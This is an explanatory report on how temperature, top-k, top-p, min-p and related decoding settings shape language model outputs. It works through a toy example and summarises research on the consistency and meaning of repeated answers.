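# How temperature, top-k and top-p settings affect the consistency and meaning of language model outputs

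## How does a language model choose its next word?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At each step, it calculates a probability for every entry in a fixed list of words and word fragments. A second, much simpler procedure called decoding then picks one entry. Temperature, top-k and top-p are decoding settings. Without changing the model, they affect how often the same question gets the same answer, and sometimes whether two answers to it mean the same thing.

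### From text to scores

The entries in the list are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) put the usual size of the list, called the vocabulary, at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens, and no model could store a probability for each. Instead, the model has a rule for the next token only. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it.

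The model condenses the text so far (the user's question, any instructions and the answer up to that point) into one long row of numbers called the context vector. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of the same length, fixed by training. To score a token, the model multiplies the two rows entry by entry, adds up the results, and adds a constant that belongs to the token. The total is the token's raw score, or logit. Hydari and Iqbal show this with rows of only two numbers. A context of (1.0, 0.5) and a token with (2.0, 1.0) give 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, while the same context and a token with (−1.0, 0.0) give −1.0. Real models use thousands of numbers per row, but the arithmetic is the same. The token rows stay fixed while the context vector changes with every new token, so a word can score high in one sentence and low in the next.

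Logits can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. To turn them into probabilities, the software applies a function with the name softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "When we got there, the shop was" and, for simplicity, that only five tokens can come next: "closed", "shut", "empty", "open" and "flooded", with logits 2.81, 2.12, 1.61, 0.85 and 0. Their exponentials are about 16.61, 8.33, 5.00, 2.34 and 1, which total 33.28. Dividing each by the total gives the next-token distribution, 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that adding the same constant to every logit would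 leave this distribution unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. For example, "closed" is twice as likely as "shut" because its logit is 0.69 higher.

### The draw, and the loop around it

A selection rule then picks the next token using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here "closed". The alternative is sampling, which Aboulalaâ explains as throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1. The line is cut into five pieces whose lengths are the five probabilities, and the piece the dart hits is the next token. In software, a pseudo-random number generator gives the dart's position as a number between 0 and 1. In the shop example the cuts fall at 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97, so a draw of 0.62 lands on "shut". If the programmer restarts the generator from the same seed and nothing else has changed, it produces the same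 number and the next token is "shut" again.

The chosen token then joins the context, the model computes a new context vector and new logits, and the decoder picks again. This loop runs until the answer ends. Ordinary generation never revises a token, and every later distribution depends on the tokens already in the context. For example, the words likely to follow "the shop was shut" differ a little from those likely to follow "the shop was closed", and a great deal from those likely to follow "the shop was open".

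Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but the resulting text may not be the most probable overall. Suppose "closed" has a probability of 0.50 and "shut" has 0.25, and the best next token has a probability of 0.3 after "closed" and 0.8 after "shut". Greedy decoding chooses "closed", and the resulting pair has a probability of 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the best pair starting with "shut" has 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The most probable text is also not always what a reader wants. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for high-probability continuations with GPT-2, a model from the same year, produced bland text that got stuck in loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. Much of the later interest in decoding settings comes from trying to avoid both problems.

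### Temperature

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lowering T below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, while raising it above 1 shrinks the gaps and flattens the distribution. Raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same distribution, because each logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that cancels.

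Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability. The five squares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009, which total 0.3408, and dividing each by that total gives the left-hand column below. Setting T = 2 takes the square roots of the original probabilities, which total 2.03 before rescaling.

| Candidate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| shut | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
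| empty | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| open | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| flooded | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Chance that two runs pick the same word | 58% | 34% | 24% |

Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and the probability of "shut" hardly changes between T = 1 and T = 2. The large relative changes are among the least likely words. "Flooded" loses more than nine tenths of its probability when T drops to 0.5, and its probability nearly triples when T rises to 2. Temperature can also change which word a given random draw selects, so a draw of 0.62 gives "closed" at T = 0.5, "shut" at T = 1 and "empty" at T = 2.

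The last row gives the probability that two independent runs choose the same token, which is the simplest measure of how repeatable the choice is. Both runs pick "closed" with probability 0.50 × 0.50, both pick "shut" with probability 0.25 × 0.25, and so on. Adding up the five squares gives 0.34 at T = 1, compared with 0.58 at T = 0.5 and 0.24 at T = 2. If an answer contained ten such independent choices, two runs would match in all ten about once in 250 tries at T = 0.5 and about once in 47,000 at T = 1. Real answers match more often than that because at many positions, such as the word after "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability.

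As T falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and sampling turns into greedy decoding. If several tokens tie for the top, the formula's limit splits the probability equally among them, whereas the usual code picks whichever comes first in the list. T = 0 itself would mean dividing by zero, so, as Hydari and Iqbal note, software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually treats it as a special case and switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service may not return identical answers, because of hardware and the way providers run their models. As T grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely, with a probability of 20% in the example or one in 50,000 with a vocabulary of that size, and the output is gibberish. At any T above 0, every token keeps some chance of being chosen. The truncation rules, top-k, top-p and min-p, remove candidates outright,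 and software often applies them together with temperature.

The name "temperature" comes from physics by way of early neural networks. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) described a network of units that are each either on or off. Each overall state of the network has an energy, a number that measures how badly the state violates the constraints of the problem. A network that only moved to lower energy would get stuck in mediocre solutions, so they made each unit switch on at random, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T)). Here ΔE is how much lower the network's energy is with the unit on, and T, in their words, "acts like temperature". This is the softmax formula for two candidates, with low energy corresponding to a high logit. They advised starting at a high temperature, so that the network ignores small differences in energy, and cooling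 gradually, as in the annealing of metal. Text generation uses the same formula, generally without the cooling.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the general form with many candidates, but uses it for a different purpose. Hinton and colleagues raised T so that a large network's small probabilities would have more influence on a smaller network being trained to imitate it. Holtzman and colleagues credit the 1985 paper for the idea and list uses of temperature in text generation from 2017 onwards.

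### When are two answers the same?

The 34% in the table is how often two runs choose the same word, but "closed" and "shut" are different words for the same fact. If the two are treated as a single outcome with probability 0.75, two runs agree on the meaning 85% of the time at T = 0.5, 59% at T = 1 and 41% at T = 2. Raising the temperature lowers both kinds of agreement here, but agreement on meaning is much higher than agreement on wording, so a report that an answer "changed" in most repeated runs could refer to either the wording or the meaning.

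Output consistency is how often repeated runs of the same prompt give the same answer, and a consistency figure means little unless the measure is stated. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a paper on using language models to evaluate trust, uses a strict measure that counts an item as consistent only if all five runs are identical. By that standard, the choice at the shop door is consistent only 3% of the time at T = 1, although any two runs match a third of the time. A model can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it always answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of France. In the *LLM4Trust* experiments, lower temperatures made outputs more uniform but showed no clear relation to accuracy.

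Semantic variation is difference in meaning among repeated answers. The usual way to measure it comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question and group together answers that imply each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Then they compute the entropy (a standard measure of spread) over the groups instead of over the word sequences. Answers that are nearly identical in characters can also differ in meaning. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer "KRASG12 C" in one run, which is correct, and "KRASG12 D" in another, which is wrong.

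Grouping answers by meaning depends on a tool that compares them, and these tools make mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so treated the model as uncertain about a date it had right. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the common tools on sets of a thousand pairs of answers. A general sentence-comparison model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. A model built to detect implication gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. Published figures for semantic variation include such errors, so they can be too high or too low.

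More randomness in the choice of tokens does not always produce more varied meaning. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which language models interact with one another. At a temperature of 2, some model families produced unexpectedly little diversity of meaning across runs. Many of the words differed, but the text was often fragmented and aimless. The paper concludes only that varied tokens do not always produce varied ideas, not that higher temperatures reduce variety in general.

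Semantic drift happens within a single text, when it moves away from the meaning set by the prompt or by its own earlier words. If an answer begins "the shop was closed" and two sentences later has the narrator buying bread there, it has drifted, which is visible from one run. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) defines drift as divergence from the prompt's subject that brings a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines it mathematically as the distance between the text so far and a reference text. If that distance measures meaning, paraphrasing leaves it at zero, and it becomes positive only once the text so far rules out the intended meaning. For example, if the reference has "closed", choosing "shut" adds no drift, but choosing "open" does.

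A model can therefore drift consistently, since greedy decoding may wander off the subject in the same way every time. Answers can also vary in meaning without drift. A model asked to name a fruit might say "apple" in one run and "pear" in the next, and both answer the question. Spataru and colleagues offer some evidence that drift depends less on the decoder than one might guess. They measured how cleanly biographies written by language models split into true facts followed by false ones, and changing the decoding strategy altered the score only slightly.

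The same word can mean different things in different papers. For example, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for the differences among twenty or thirty repeated runs of one prompt, which this report calls a lack of output consistency.

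## How do top-k, top-p and min-p limit the choice?

Sampling can pick any token in the vocabulary, even one that makes no sense in context. Truncation sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and samples from those. Top-k, top-p and min-p differ only in which tokens they keep. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a fixed threshold. Min-p takes a fixed fraction of the top token's probability as its cutoff and drops every token that falls below it.

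### Repetitive text and incoherent text

Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p, measured repetition, one of the two problems that truncation addresses. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, collected 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase three or more times in a row. Greedy decoding got stuck in 74% of passages, compared with 0.3% for human text. This happens because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model gives to the next repetition, and once repeating the phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding cannot stop. The probability rose in this way for most phrases they tried, even random ones.

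Sampling from the full distribution got stuck in only 0.2% of passages, but the text made little sense. One continuation of a story about stranded whales reported a migration of "umidauda", apparently a bird the model had made up. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, which consists of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have a substantial one. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a sentence of 20 tokens has a 64% chance of containing at least one token from it. An odd token can also make later text worse, because it becomes part of the context for every later prediction. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) point out in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* that a model has not seen such mistakes in training.

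Human writing is less predictable than greedy decoding and more predictable than full sampling. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a model, and a value of 12 is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4, compared with 1.5 for greedy decoding and 22.7 for full sampling. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid the most predictable wording because there is little point in stating the obvious. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but doesn't exclude them, and below about 0.9 the generated passages became much more repetitive. These results come from GPT-2, which had no post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), so they may not carry over to current chat models.

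### Top-k

Fan and colleagues built a system to write short stories from one-line premises. At each step, their decoder kept the k = 10 most probable words, divided each one's probability by the total of the ten, and drew the next word from these new probabilities. With a vocabulary of about 105,000 words, this left about one word in ten thousand to choose from. They found this method much more effective than beam search, which extends several high-probability texts in parallel and tended to give short, generic sentences.

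In the shop example, the candidates "closed", "shut", "empty", "open" and "flooded" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-k with k = 2 keeps "closed" and "shut" and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. "Empty" would also fit the sentence well, but it can no longer be chosen.

No single k suits every position. Hundreds of words may be reasonable after "the", but there is only one good answer after "The capital of France is". A small k makes the text bland in the first case, while a large k admits bad candidates in the second, and rescaling then raises their probability. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, k = 40 gave a perplexity of 6.9, well below that of human text, while k = 640 gave 13.8, close to the human figure. On a combined measure of quality and diversity, k = 640 scored 0.94 and top-p scored 0.97. A large k can therefore do nearly as well as top-p on average, but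 Holtzman and colleagues warn that the text swings between predictable and incoherent.

### Top-p

Top-p replaces the fixed number with a fixed amount of probability. The decoder sorts the tokens from most to least probable, adds up their probabilities, and stops as soon as the running total reaches p. The tokens up to that point form the nucleus, which is why top-p also goes by the name of nucleus sampling. In symbols, the nucleus is the smallest set V for which

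Σ_{x in V} P(x) ≥ p

The decoder then divides each probability in V by the set's total and draws.

With p = 0.8, the running totals in the shop example are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The third word takes the total past 0.8, so the decoder keeps "closed", "shut" and "empty" and rescales them to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. The kept words hold 90% of the probability rather than 80% because the rule includes the full probability of the word that crosses the threshold. If "closed" had a probability of 0.85, it would be the only word left. The main advantage over top-k is that the number of kept words can change with the probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus, or set of kept tokens, usually contains between one and a thousand tokens. With p = 0.95, GPT-2's text had a perplexity of 13.1 and got stuck in 0.4% of passages.

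Top-p relies on the same share of the probability being trustworthy at every position. This fails at high temperatures, which move probability into the tail. At T = 2, the running totals in the example become 0.35, 0.59, 0.78 and 0.91, so top-p = 0.8 now keeps a fourth word, "open". With a real vocabulary, it may keep thousands of extra tokens. Top-p can also cut too much when one token has nearly all the probability, as tests by Hewitt and colleagues show below.

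### Min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p to deal with high temperatures. The decoder finds the probability of the most likely token, p_max, multiplies it by a fraction m that the user chooses, and keeps every token with

P(x) ≥ m × p_max

Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least m times that of the most likely token. "Turning Up the Heat: Min-p Sampling for Creative and Coherent LLM Outputs" recommends setting m between 0.05 and 0.1. Because the cutoff rises with the top token's probability, fewer tokens remain when one dominates than when the distribution is flat.

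With m = 0.2, the min-p cutoff in the shop example is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, which keeps the same three words as top-p. At T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.35 and the cutoff to 0.07. "Flooded", the least likely word, now has a probability of 0.085, so all five words remain.

In that small example min-p keeps more tokens than top-p, but a real vocabulary with a long tail can reverse the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues use a definition of a rainbow that stops where the word "light" should come next. At T = 1 the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3 these become 34.4% and 8.1%, with the rest spread over the tail. Top-p then gives "light" 38%, and about two draws in five land outside the six most probable tokens, on tokens that together had only about 0.1% at T = 1. Min-p keeps only "light", at 81%, and "sunlight", at 19%, both of which are correct. The figures fit m = 0.1,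 which puts the cutoff at 3.44%, just above the 3.4% for "water". With m = 0.05, "water", "sunshine", "a" and "moisture" would also have been kept.

Min-p slows the growth of the candidate set as the temperature rises, but doesn't stop it. Dividing the logits by T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T, so a min-p cutoff of m applied after temperature is the same as a cutoff of m^T applied to the original distribution. At T = 3, m = 0.1 admits any token that was originally at least a thousandth as likely as the most likely one.

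Min-p can also fail at T = 1, because it compares each token only with the most likely one. Suppose a model completing "Her name was" gives 10% to "Anna" and 0.09% to each of a thousand other names. With m = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.5%, so min-p removes every name except "Anna". Top-p = 0.9 would keep about 890 names. Real distributions are less lopsided, but one likely token followed by many much less likely ones is not unusual. Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves both quality and variety at high temperatures, though other researchers dispute this.

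### Temperature before or after the cut

All the figures above for T = 2 come from applying temperature before truncating. If truncation comes first, the sampler chooses the candidates from the original distribution and then flattens the probabilities of those that remain. With either top-p = 0.8 or min-p = 0.2, it keeps "closed", "shut" and "empty" and takes the square roots of their probabilities, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15.

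| Setting at T = 2 | closed | shut | empty | open | flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Top-k = 2, either order | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.8, temperature first | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.8, temperature last | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p = 0.2, temperature first | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Min-p = 0.2, temperature last | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

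With the same settings and a temperature above 1, the model says the shop is open in 14% of runs when temperature is applied before top-p, and never when it is applied after. The order matters only because it can change which words survive. If the same words survive, their final probabilities are the same in both orders. Below T = 1, applying temperature first can keep fewer words. At T = 0.5, for example, top-p = 0.8 keeps two words if temperature comes first and three if it comes last. Top-k gives the same result in both orders because temperature never changes the ranking.

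Raschka's explanation of the sampling settings notes that programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after truncation. Nguyen and colleagues report that two widely used libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, compute the min-p cutoff after temperature. *Sampling parameters*, a guide to the program mistral.rs, lists temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p. Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, a program for running models on one's own computer, gives a default order with temperature last. Its defaults are a temperature of 0.8, top-k = 40, top-p = 0.95 and min-p = 0.05, all applied together, although Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining truncation rules. At those defaults, the same four words in the shop example survive in either order, but the order could matter when someone copies a high-temperature setting from one program to another.

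In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for choosing the candidates independently of temperature, so that a high temperature can spread the choice among plausible tokens without letting in implausible ones. Their method, min-k, sorts the logits and looks for a sharp drop. It divides the gap after the first token by 1, the gap after the second by 2, and so on, then cuts the list at the gap with the largest result. Temperature scales all the gaps by the same factor, so the cut stays in the same place.

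On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, stayed between 75% and 77% with min-k from T = 1 to T = 10. With top-p, it fell from 76% at T = 1 to 2.5% at T = 3. These results don't isolate the effect of choosing the candidates before flattening, because top-k with k = 20 also fell, from 75% to 10% over the same range, and the order makes no difference for top-k. Choosing the candidates first helps only if the set is already small where the model is confident. Min-k may achieve this partly by being strict. In the shop example, the weighted gaps are 0.69, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.21, so min-k keeps only "closed" and writes the same word at every temperature.

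### Truncation as undoing smoothing

Cutting the tail works, but it seems odd that a model trained to predict text should need it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace the need to training. For each token of the training text, the model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so ruling out a token that then appears is extremely costly, and the model learns to leave a little probability everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues write the model's distribution as a mixture:

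P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

P_true is the distribution of real text, Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Adding Q is a form of smoothing. On this view, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing by finding the words that have some probability under P_true.

A 5-gram model, an older kind that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four, illustrates the problem. Without smoothing, its text is coherent over short stretches. Smoothing it with a uniform distribution, which gives every word the same probability, makes the text turn to nonsense as soon as the sampler draws a word from the uniform part, because the next four-word context never occurred in the training data.

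Two principles follow from the mixture. A word with a high probability should always stay, because Q alone could not have given it that much. When every word has a low probability, the sampler should remove only the words that are low relative to the rest. Top-p breaks the first principle. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" 0.96, so top-p = 0.95 removes all other words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" 0.96, and top-p removes "was" and "'s". Min-p, introduced after Hewitt and colleagues' paper, has the same problem here. With m = 0.05, the cutoff after "Donald" is 0.048, which is more than all the other words have together (0.04).

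A simple alternative, epsilon-sampling, keeps every word above a fixed probability such as 0.0003. It handles "My name" well but cuts too much after a word like "The", where GPT-2 with top-p allows more than ten thousand continuations. Hewitt and colleagues' main proposal, eta-sampling, lowers the cutoff when the distribution is flat. It keeps every word with a probability above

η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h))

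Here h is the entropy of the distribution (using natural logarithms), and exp(−h) is the probability each word would have in a distribution of equally likely words with the same entropy. If ε = 0.0009, its square root is 0.03, so the cutoff stays at 0.0009 until the entropy exceeds that of about 33 equally likely words. The cutoff then falls as entropy rises, reaching 0.00003 at the entropy of a thousand equally likely words. In the shop example, the entropy is below that of four equally likely words, so the cutoff is 0.0009 and all five candidates remain.

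Hewitt and colleagues showed people the opening and ending of long documents by GPT-2 Large and asked which ending was more likely to belong to the same document. Evaluators preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%, with most of the rest judging them equal. The researchers also gave the model the openings of popular Wikipedia biographies, with the last three tokens repeated five extra times. The model kept repeating in 47% of cases with top-p and 26% with eta-sampling. An automatic measure of text quality showed almost no difference. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while eta-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues accept that top-p may be better for answering questions. Whether top-p cuts too much therefore depends on whether the user wants several plausible continuations or one correct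 answer.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that removing tokens below a probability threshold can ensure that every remaining token has some probability in real text. However, no cutoff is guaranteed to keep every such token, because a token's true probability may be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Words that truncation puts out of reach

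Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured this loss using human writing. They feed a text to a model one token at a time. At each position, they apply the truncation rule to the model's distribution and check whether the writer's actual next token survives. The exclusion rate is the share of positions where it does not:

exclusion rate = (number of human tokens outside the kept set) / (number of human tokens)

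They used 5,261 English texts: 1,947 passages of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports. The models were GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B, all with publicly available weights. The table gives averages over the five models. It includes locally typical sampling, which favours tokens about as surprising as the average draw from the distribution.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
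|---|---|---|
| Top-k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Epsilon = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |
| Typical, 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 |

Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes, on average, about nine of every 100 tokens in human-written text. For the same number of kept tokens, epsilon- and eta-sampling exclude fewer human choices than top-p because they don't stop at a fixed total probability. Epsilon-sampling excludes the fewest despite its failure after "The", perhaps because such flat distributions are too rare to affect the average much. The study did not test min-p.

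Much of the exclusion results from truncation itself and would occur even if the model predicted human writing perfectly. A rule that keeps 92% of the probability excludes about 8% of human tokens, and the rates in the study follow this pattern closely. A low exclusion rate also does not guarantee good text, since sampling from the full distribution excludes nothing and produced the incoherent passages that led to truncation.

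Top-k excludes content words, such as nouns and verbs, more often than function words, such as "the" and "of". In a separate analysis of 600 texts with three sizes of GPT-2, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words. At k = 50, the figures were 24% and 3%. A synonym with the same meaning may still be available. If a writer chose "shut" and top-k excluded it, the sampler could still write "closed".

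## How much do repeated answers differ, and why do they differ even at temperature zero?

Temperature, top-k and top-p change the odds at each step of generation, but users see finished answers, which can differ in wording, conclusion or both. Researchers measure these differences in several ways, and the same set of answers can look fairly consistent by one measure and completely inconsistent by another.

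### Measures of consistency

Suppose a user asks a model five times whether a shop is open on Sundays and gets these replies:

1. No, the shop is closed on Sundays.
2. No, the shop is closed on Sundays.
3. No, the shop is shut on Sundays.
4. The shop is closed on Sundays.
5. Yes, the shop is open on Sundays.

The strictest measure of consistency is the share of questions on which N runs return exactly the same raw text, character for character. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) call it TARr@N in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, where TAR stands for total agreement rate. A looser version, TARa@N, compares only the final answers. The five replies above don't match on either measure. Without the fifth, they would agree on the answer but still not on the text.

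The unique output fraction is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, here 4/5 = 0.8. It cannot reach zero, because five identical replies still contain one distinct text and score 0.2.

Jaccard similarity measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words in both. Replies 1 and 3 share six words out of eight, so they score 0.75, and the average over all ten pairs is 0.71. Reply 4 scores 0.63 against both reply 3, which means the same thing, and reply 5, which contradicts it. Jaccard similarity therefore does not measure meaning, which requires a comparison like the grouping used to calculate semantic entropy.

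| Measure | Score for the five replies |
|---|---|
| All texts identical (TARr@5) | 0 |
| All final answers the same (TARa@5) | 0 |
| Unique output fraction | 0.80 |
| Average word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.71 |
| Pairs of replies with identical text | 10% |
| Pairs of replies with the same final answer | 60% |
| Replies that give the most common answer | 80% |

Some scores, such as how often all runs agree, also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives a certain answer 95% of the time, five runs will all give that answer 77% of the time, but ten runs will do so only 60% of the time. Such a score from ten runs is not comparable with one from five.

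### Repeating and rewording a prompt

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (January 2026), Claire Nicholson ran the same prompts repeatedly on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model accessed over the internet, and llama3.1-8b, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that ran on a single graphics processor. The main set had 100 prompts, run 30 times each, and a smaller set had 25 prompts, run 20 times each. Some prompts were open-ended requests for a summary or advice, and others set a style or constraint, such as a three-line haiku about rain. Top-p was 1 and there was no top-k limit, so temperature was the only decoding setting that varied.

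Nicholson also tried swapping in synonyms or rephrasing the prompt while keeping its meaning. In a separate variation, she included each answer in the next prompt.

| Model and prompt | Unique fraction, T = 0 | Word overlap, T = 0 | Unique fraction, T = 0.7 | Word overlap, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4o-mini, reworded prompt | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
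| gpt-4o-mini, answer fed back | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| llama3.1-8b, same prompt | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| llama3.1-8b, reworded prompt | 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| llama3.1-8b, answer fed back | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

At temperature 0, about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct, or roughly seven different texts in thirty runs. For llama3.1-8b the figure was about 9%, or roughly three texts in thirty runs. Nicholson uses this fraction to estimate the chance that a second call gives a new answer, but it is a poor estimate because thirty identical replies would score 0.03, although the chance of a new answer would be close to zero.

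At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, so the fraction of unique outputs was near its maximum and could no longer distinguish one model or prompt from another. Word overlap still could. Two replies to the same prompt shared about half their words, though some of these were words such as "the" and "of", which appear in almost any English text.

Rewording the prompt at temperature 0 more than doubled the fraction of unique outputs for gpt-4o-mini and tripled it for llama3.1-8b. A reworded prompt is a new input, so greedy decoding can give a different output even on a system with no randomness. Raising the temperature changed the text more than rewording did. Word overlap for llama3.1-8b fell from 0.97 to 0.79 with reworded prompts, and to 0.47 with the same prompt at temperature 0.7. Both models are small and no longer recent, and the study measured only the wording of the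 outputs.

### Labels and other short answers

A model that has to choose one label from a list has far less room to vary. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had models sort app release notes into seven categories and app reviews into nine, and measured how often the label stayed the same over three runs. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, Mistral Large's consistency rate fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on release notes and from 0.911 to 0.611 on reviews. GPT-4.1's rate on release notes hardly changed, from 0.970 to 0.968. At temperature 2, outputs often strayed so far from the required format that the researchers could not identify a label and left those results out.

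The effect of temperature on a label depends on how probable the label already is. If one of two labels has a probability of 99% at T = 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers it to about 95.5%, and three runs all agree 87% of the time. If the label starts at 70%, the same change lowers it to 64%, and three runs all agree only 31% of the time. A model's consistency can therefore differ a great deal between two classification tasks at the same setting.

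*LLM4Trust* (2026) tested models on a reasoning task in which they combined ratings along several paths to work out how far one member of a network should trust another. Outputs became more uniform at lower temperatures, and the more accurate models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, were also more stable.

More recent models also differ in how consistently they answer. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered two survey questions as a given respondent would, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. The study measured agreement between the repeated answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. Much smaller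 models do worse. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50–80% of multiple-choice questions consistently at low temperatures.

### Settings that should give identical answers

An identical prompt should always produce an identical answer when temperature is 0, top-p is 1 and the seed is fixed. Atil and colleagues tested this by running five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. Each cell below gives the share of questions on which all ten runs chose the same option, followed by the share on which all ten wrote the same text. The navigation task asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point.

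| Model | Navigation | College mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% / 46% | 89% / 76% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% / 46% | 50% / 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98% / 64% | 25% / 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% / 86% | 22% / 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 85% / 50% | 7% / 0% |

Over ten runs on college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option every time for half the questions, but it never produced ten identical texts for any question. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more consistent but much less accurate, with a median accuracy of 38% compared with GPT-4o's 69%. Across all the tasks, however, more accurate models tended to give more consistent answers.

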